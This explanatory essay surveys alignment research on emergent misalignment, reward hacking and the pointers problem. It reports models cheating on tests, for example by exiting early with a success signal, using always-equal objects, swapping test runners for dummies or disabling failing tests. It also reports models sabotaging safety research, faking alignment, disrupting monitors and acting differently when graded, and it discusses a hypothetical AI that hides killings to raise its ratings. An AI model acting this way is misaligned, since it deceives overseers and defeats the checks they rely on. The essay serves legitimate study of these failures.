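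When Anthropic researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of a grader, some of the model's habits of style and presentation became less common. These habits therefore depend partly on that representation, although nothing a user writes seems to change them. Nostalgebraist interpreted the result as the model caring less about what the grader wanted. Anthropic also found that the representation was less active in ordinary use than in the relevant training environments, which supports his view that the setting matters.

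A researcher who had worked on both the metagaming study and the grader-gap test objected that nostalgebraist relied too much on his own experience. The researcher said that other people regularly see models reward-hack during routine programming, and that the grader-gap test was an attempt to show rigorously that models adapt to what they believe the grader wants. Nostalgebraist answered that he already accepted this, and that he was claiming the behaviour depends on context, not that it never occurs. The researcher found this claim more reasonable but much weaker than what his essay had implied.

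Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that aim to appear successful and that barely seem to try on tasks whose results are very hard to check. The researcher cited it as evidence of reward hacking in everyday use, while Nostalgebraist considered these problems reflexes, because they persist even when the user makes clear that he doesn't want them.

The grader gap could help settle this, because a reflex should produce a gap near zero, as the habit of writing loops would, while flexible pursuit should produce a large one. The late o3 checkpoint's gap of 78 points is far too large for a reflex, but it came from an artificial task and a version of the model without safety training. Nobody has yet reported the same test on a released model doing the kind of work nostalgebraist gives it.

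Such a test would also have to separate the effect of grading from the effect of long unsupervised work, since the two usually occur together. One reader of the essay pointed out that graded tasks tend to be long jobs that a model does alone, while much everyday work consists of short exchanges with a person who can correct it. The reader's own agents behaved well under supervision, but after hours alone with a few hundred tests, they sometimes disabled the ones they could not pass. If long unsupervised work causes the cheating, models should also cheat on long unsupervised jobs that look nothing like a test.

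## Training on insecure code, and whether a model can learn to aim at goodness

Unlike the CoinRun agent, which learned something narrower than its designers intended, language models sometimes learn something much broader than the behaviour in their training examples. In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice. They called this *emergent misalignment*, where "misalignment" means aims or conduct that depart from what a system's developers wanted.

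### What the insecure code taught

The training set paired 6,000 requests for Python help with answers that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that the trained model was then asked questions unrelated to code, and that 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, as were 6% of its answers to a list of 48. The 6% figure is the better guide to the model's general conduct because the researchers had fixed that list in advance. The blog Astral Codex Ten reports that the model also advised a bored user to try random expired medications.

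The researchers also trained models on two comparison sets. One paired the same requests with secure code, and it caused no broad misalignment. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. Since the answers were the same, the flawed code alone cannot have caused the broad misalignment, and something about what the code implied must have mattered.

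Training on the classroom version can also cause misalignment, though the usual questions rarely reveal it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on this version and again found almost no misalignment on those questions. But when they added a line to each question saying that the user was preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. One said that women belong in the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with the same added line. GPT-4o trained on the classroom version reached only 0.3%, so the effect varies between models.

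Many other training sets have similar effects. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Each set caused broad misalignment, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more of it than absurd advice. Harmless training examples can also have broad effects. Models that learned to use nineteenth-century names for birds, such as "Brown Titlark" for the American pipit, started to behave like nineteenth-century people in other ways.

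### Why a narrow lesson spreads

One explanation is that training treats the examples as evidence about who is speaking. Let $M$ be the hypothesis that the assistant is malicious and $H$ the hypothesis that it is helpful. If a malicious assistant gives flawed code with probability $p_M$ and a helpful one with probability $p_H$, then after $n$ flawed answers

$$\frac{P(M)}{P(H)} \text{ grows by a factor of } \left(\frac{p_M}{p_H}\right)^{n}$$

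Suppose the odds of malice start at one in a million, and a malicious assistant is ten times as likely as a benign one to slip in a flaw that nobody asked for. Six such examples then make the odds even. If the user asks for flawed code for a class, both kinds of assistant are equally likely to provide it, so the odds don't change. This accounts for the classroom result. But 6,000 examples should make malice almost certain, and GPT-4o still answered most questions normally, so training does not carry out this inference exactly.

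Two rival explanations do not involve any inference about a speaker. The first is that the changes that help a model write insecure code happen to affect unrelated behaviour too. The second, put forward in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), is that narrow training erodes the alignment that earlier training had built. Wang and colleagues found evidence against a simple version of the second explanation when they repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

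Wang and colleagues' evidence for a speaker comes from the model's internal activity. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into many separate features, and looked for features that became more active after the harmful training. The most influential one, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responded to text in which morally questionable characters speak. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed misalignment. Some reasoning models that they had rewarded for bad advice also wrote about having a "bad boy" persona.

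Nadaf checked whether such a structure exists before the harmful training. He had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a smaller open model, read the same answers attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one, so any difference in the model's internal activity had to come from the description of the speaker. The differences for four subject areas, including code and sports, largely overlapped. Removing them from the model's activity throughout a later harmful fine-tune (training on a small, specialised set) cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

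This is good causal evidence, with two weaknesses. Removing the structure also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment did not separate the two. In Nadaf's own fine-tunes, the classroom version produced at least as much misalignment as the plain insecure code (4.5 to 8.0% of answers, against 1.8 to 5.2%). The contrast that made the original result striking appeared in the first training update but not in this model's later answers.

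If the character already exists, a small change can make the model use it. A narrow rule such as "write flawed code when someone asks for Python, and otherwise behave well" requires a distinction that the model did not need to learn in pretraining. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises research finding that the broad solution is more stable than the narrow one and achieves a lower training penalty. The broad solution can be simpler in a pretrained network, unlike in CoinRun, where the narrow habit was the simple one.

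However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect depended heavily on minor properties of the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for the spread as an open question, because researchers have tested each explanation on a different set of models and data.

### The hopeful reading

According to Astral Codex Ten, some people in AI safety, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, speculated that emergent misalignment was very good news. They had feared that training on particular examples would produce good behaviour only in a few narrow situations, while the system's other goals came from elsewhere. But if a few thousand bad examples can select a general concept of badness, a modest number of good ones might select a general concept of goodness, which the model has already learned from human writing. That concept would also cover situations developers had not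 anticipated.

Wang and colleagues found some support for the idea that good examples generalise too. They took a GPT-4o model that training on insecure code had made misaligned, and trained it further on 120 examples of secure code. Its share of misaligned answers fell from about 15% to 0.1%. Training it instead on 120 examples of correct health advice, which had nothing to do with code, lowered the share to 0.5%.

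This recovery may be less impressive than it seems. *An Emergent Mirage* found that a few good examples also appeared to restore a model almost at once, but mainly because of a difference in answer length. With that difference removed, the models could repeatedly switch between misalignment and alignment. Dubiński and colleagues gave a misaligned GPT-4o 10,000 examples of good conduct, and it passed the usual tests. When they asked it to format its answers as Python strings, as in its earlier training, it still gave misaligned answers about 0.4% of the time, while GPT-4o without this extra training never did.

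A deeper objection is that training may select a kind of character rather than a moral concept. Wang and colleagues' toxic persona feature made the model talk like a comically evil character, and several of the other influential features involved sarcasm or satire. These features resemble a stock villain from human writing more than an accurate theory of wrongdoing. They also have different effects. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas strengthening a satire feature could produce factual errors. So there may be no single concept of badness for training to find, and a model trained on good conduct might likewise learn to play a good character as people have described one.

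The bird names illustrate the difference. A nineteenth-century character has the views of that time, including that a woman's place is in the home, which many writers then described as good. A model that aimed at goodness as those writers described it would inherit their mistake, however sincerely it pursued that aim. But human writing also contains arguments against the views of its time, and a model that had learned the whole discussion might do better than any one character in it. The experiments do not yet show whether a model acquires a description of goodness like theirs or learns the whole discussion.

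### From cheating to sabotage

Training on insecure code is artificial, since no developer would deliberately teach it, but reward hacking arises without anyone intending it. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that learned to cheat in the company's real programming environments also became broadly misaligned.

The researchers first made sure the model knew how to cheat, either by describing the tricks in its prompt or by training it on invented documents about them. One trick was to end the program before any tests had run, with a signal that means success. Another was to create an object that counts as equal to everything, so every comparison with the right answer succeeds. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward whatever passed the tests, and the model learned to use the tricks.

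The model also learned things that nobody had rewarded. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that it considered harmful goals, cooperated with imagined criminals, pretended to share its developers' aims and sabotaged research on preventing reward hacking. The AI researcher Meinke regards the sabotage as mild evidence that the model had come to value reward as a concept, because its aim was to let future copies of itself get reward easily. A model that sought only a high score on its current task would have had no reason to help future copies.

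Anthropic found three ways to prevent or reduce the spread. The first was to stop the cheating, and the second was to add varied safety training. The third, called *inoculation prompting*, was to tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model still learns to hack, but the misconduct does not spread. Strictly forbidding the hacks, by contrast, made sabotage and lying more likely. As with insecure code requested for a class, cheating with permission is much weaker evidence about character than cheating against orders.

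*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) confirms the main result. Models that had learned to hack with an inoculating prompt scored about as well on tests of misalignment as models that had never learned to hack. Its other result is harder to reconcile with the explanation. The researchers trained a model on documents saying that reward hacking is compatible with good conduct. The model defended this belief in debate and approved of its own hacks, but the belief did not stop misalignment from spreading. Perhaps the spread depends on the instruction in the prompt when the model cheats rather than on the opinion it expresses when asked.

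Inoculation can also leave a model misaligned when its prompt contains a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction telling it to do so. When they tested it on other questions with that instruction, 21.6% of its answers were misaligned if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. The second setup is closer to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. In that second setup, a harmless instruction with similar wording did not trigger any misalignment.

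### A partial replication

Outside researchers could not repeat Anthropic's experiment exactly because they did not have its environments or models. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, March 2026) reports an attempt at the UK AI Security Institute that used open models, competitive programming problems and the same kinds of tricks. The researchers started from Anthropic's six misalignment tests, dropped two, and had a stricter AI judge score the other four, because the original judges had sometimes counted gibberish and confusion as bad intent.

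The models usually learned to cheat, but whether they became misaligned depended on the model and the test. These are the rates of misaligned behaviour in the four runs where models learned the tricks from documents and went on to use them:

| Model and run | Questions from the insecure-code study | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 65% |
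| Olmo 7B, second | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10% | 39% |
| Olmo 32B, first | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9% | 25% |
| Olmo 32B, second | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15% | 15% |

Only the last column looks alarming, and a model with a generally bad character should have done worse in the others too. The 7B model is a doubtful case, because a copy that could not cheat in training also drifted toward misalignment. The evidence for the 32B model is better.

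Inoculation gave no clear benefit here. The runs with the highest rates of disrupting monitors and framing colleagues used inoculation prompts. Golechha and colleagues ran that comparison with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. They had noticed that models under such a penalty often cheated while pretending in their written reasoning to solve the problem honestly. Those models also showed less misalignment. Learning to cheat may lead to broader misalignment when a model reasons openly about cheating, but the researchers based this suggestion on only a few runs.

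### When misconduct stays confined

Other models have learned to cheat without becoming worse in general. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of hackable programming environments. Both models discovered many hacks without being told about them, and gpt-oss-120b often wrote something like "let's cheat" before using one. It once replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Yet training produced essentially no change in the results on Anthropic's misalignment tests or the questions from the insecure-code study.

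Anthropic's reward-seeking model from August 2026 also behaved well when it saw no grader. The company's risk report, quoted in a comment under *RL creates split personas*, found no signs of classic emergent misalignment in the model. In the discussion of *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, an OpenAI researcher said that OpenAI's researchers had found no villainous persona when o3 misbehaved.

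Astral Codex Ten suggests that these models have something like the classroom excuse. If a model regards hacking a grader as part of passing its training, it need not come to see itself as a villain. Yudelson and Ivanov tried to remove this excuse by telling a model, partway through training, that cheating was profoundly unsafe and a clear sign of a broken model. It briefly cheated less, then went back to cheating, and its conduct elsewhere did not change. Its reasoning never mentioned the warning. If a strict prohibition made Anthropic's earlier model worse, it should have had some effect here.

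In *RL creates split personas*, Betley offers another explanation. Rewarding a hack teaches two lessons at once, that hacking is acceptable and that hacking is acceptable *in situations like this one*. Ordinary training keeps contradicting the general lesson but never touches the conditional one. Let the log-odds of misconduct be $g$ in an ordinary conversation and $g + c$ in a graded task. With invented numbers, the process could go like this:

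| Stage | $g$ | $c$ | Misconduct in conversation | In graded tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −7 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Cheating earns reward | −4 | 3 | 1.8% | 27% |
| Ordinary training continues alongside | −7 | 6 | 0.1% | 27% |

In the last stage, ordinary training has undone the general lesson, and the graded tasks have offset this by strengthening the conditional one. A developer who looked only at conversations would conclude that the model had not changed.

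Dubiński and colleagues found this pattern when they mixed insecure code with examples of good conduct. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time. When told to answer as a Python string, it gave them 25% of the time. In another experiment, they mixed ordinary recipes with poisonous fish recipes, and the model misbehaved only when a question mentioned fish or the sea. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* provides related evidence from Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. The researchers altered its internal activity to resemble its activity when a program will grade the answer. This changed how often the model lied and chose violent actions on safety tests, although they are unsure how to interpret the result.

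Betley's explanation works less well for Yudelson and Ivanov's models, because the researchers don't describe any ordinary training that would have cancelled a general lesson. They suspect the models learned a set of exploits but only a weak tendency to use them. In new environments, the models often tried one exploit and gave up. A reader pointed out that the researchers may have missed conditional misalignment by not testing with prompts like those used in training.

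Both models became misaligned when Yudelson and Ivanov trained them on examples in the style of the original insecure-code study, so they were capable of the broader change. Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, by rewarding bad advice. When they instead let a model hack real programming tasks, it became more deceptive but scored zero on their main test of misalignment. One plausible reason is that cheating on a test harms nobody in particular, so it is weaker evidence of malice than bad advice, which harms the person who asked for it.

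In Anthropic's first study, however, cheating on tests did spread. Golechha and colleagues suggest that some models associate reward hacking with wickedness more strongly than others, depending on their pretraining data. A commenter on Yudelson and Ivanov's report adds that recent training text describes many coding assistants that cheat but are otherwise pleasant, so a newer model has a milder character to imitate. Another says that several earlier attempts to cause emergent misalignment through reward hacking failed and were never published. If so, reward hacking causes it less often than the published studies suggest.

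### The pointers problem

If training can tie a model's conduct to a broad concept, developers still need the model to have the right concept. In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI researcher John Wentworth argues that it is hard even to say what "the right concept" would mean.

People mostly care about things they do not observe directly. A parent wants a child to be happy, not to look happy. Wentworth describes such things as *latent variables*, which are quantities in a person's model of the world that the person infers from what they see. Let $X$ be a latent variable and $u(X)$ how much the person values its state. All the person can report is an estimate,

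$$E[u(X) \mid \text{evidence}]$$

and if an AI learns from such reports, it may learn to raise the estimate instead of $u(X)$.

One of Wentworth's examples is an AI that shows somebody pictures of possible worlds and asks for a rating. In some of these worlds, a mass killing is taking place in a distant country. Let $u$ be 1 for a world without a killing and 0 for a world with one. Suppose that killings occur in 10% of worlds, and that the pictures reveal 80% of them. A person who sees mass graves gives a rating of 0. A person who sees none knows that a killing could still have gone unreported, with probability $0.02/0.92$, or about 2%, and gives a rating of 0.98. The AI could then do one of three things:

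| What the AI does | Worlds without a killing | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 0.90 |
| Prevents half of the killings | 95% | 0.94 |
| Keeps every killing out of the news | 90% | 0.98 |

The last option would horrify the person, but it earns the highest rating because they do not know that the news has changed. More ratings of the same kind would not help. The AI needs a concept of the killing itself, distinct from pictures of it, and training that ties its aim to that concept.

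The first requirement can fail because the thing a person values may not exist. Wentworth imagines somebody who values the happiness of ghosts, not merely the belief that ghosts are happy. If there are no ghosts, an accurate model of the world contains nothing that corresponds to what this person wants. An AI that adopts the person's model instead will make bad predictions. The AI still has to do something if it is supposed to help this person, whereas philosophers can study thoughts about nonexistent things without acting on them.

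A commenter replied that no general formula should decide such cases, because how to handle them also depends on what the person wants. When people change their minds about what exists, they adjust what they care about. Someone who stops believing in ghosts might decide to honour the memory of the dead. An AI could learn which ways of making such changes people would endorse. This seems right, though the AI would then have to find a second concept, good revision of one's values, that is no easier to point to than the first.

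### Whether different minds share concepts

Wentworth notes that trees are an easier case than ghosts. Examining one tree tells an observer a lot about others, so even an alien with a very different model of the world would have reason to notice the pattern. The more general claim, called the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, is that many kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts if they learn about the same world. If the hypothesis is true, an AI will usually have a concept that matches the human one, and the remaining task is to attach the AI's aims to it.

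*Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which one agent's concept must have a counterpart in another's. A variable *mediates* between two parts of the observable world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, if $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$ once we know the variable. A variable is *redundant* if we can work it out from $X_1$ alone and also from $X_2$ alone. A variable with both properties is a *natural latent*.

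If one agent has a mediating variable $A$ and another has a redundant variable $B$, then $A$ determines $B$. If $B$ were still uncertain after we knew $A$, we could learn $B$ from $X_1$, and that would give us new information about $X_2$. But $A$ mediates, so once we know $A$, $X_1$ gives us no new information about $X_2$. Two agents that each have a natural latent for the same observations can therefore translate between their latents, whatever the rest of their models look like.

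For example, let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two long series of tosses of the same bent coin. The two series are independent given the coin's bias, and either one reveals the bias almost exactly. Any agent that understands why the series resemble each other must have something equivalent to the bias. In practice these conditions hold only roughly, but the theorems allow for small errors.

The evidence that real networks converge is encouraging but mixed. *Natural Latents* points out that researchers can often join parts of different networks and get a working result, and that people manage to communicate with one another and with AI systems. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024, is the stronger claim that networks with different training are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) is more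 cautious, reporting that most studies find some convergence, sometimes, between models that learned similar tasks, and that it is unclear how far the hypothesis holds. Modern language models are also trained on much of the same text, which might explain why they agree.

Goodness is a harder case than trees or coins. For it to be a natural latent, separate parts of the evidence would each have to reveal it, and people who study different parts of human life come to different conclusions about what is good. Even the reward models that Christian and colleagues compared often disagreed, although all had learned from human judgments. What people *call* good probably meets this condition better, since any large sample of writing from one culture reveals much the same usage. Training on text should therefore favor that concept over a concept of goodness that could show where the usage is wrong.

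The difference hardly matters for the mass killing. People condemn secret killings in their writing as well as reported ones, so a model that aimed at what people call good would already do better than the AI that learned from ratings. The difference matters more when people have not yet noticed that something is wrong, as with the nineteenth-century writers, or when a capable AI makes something possible that nobody has described.
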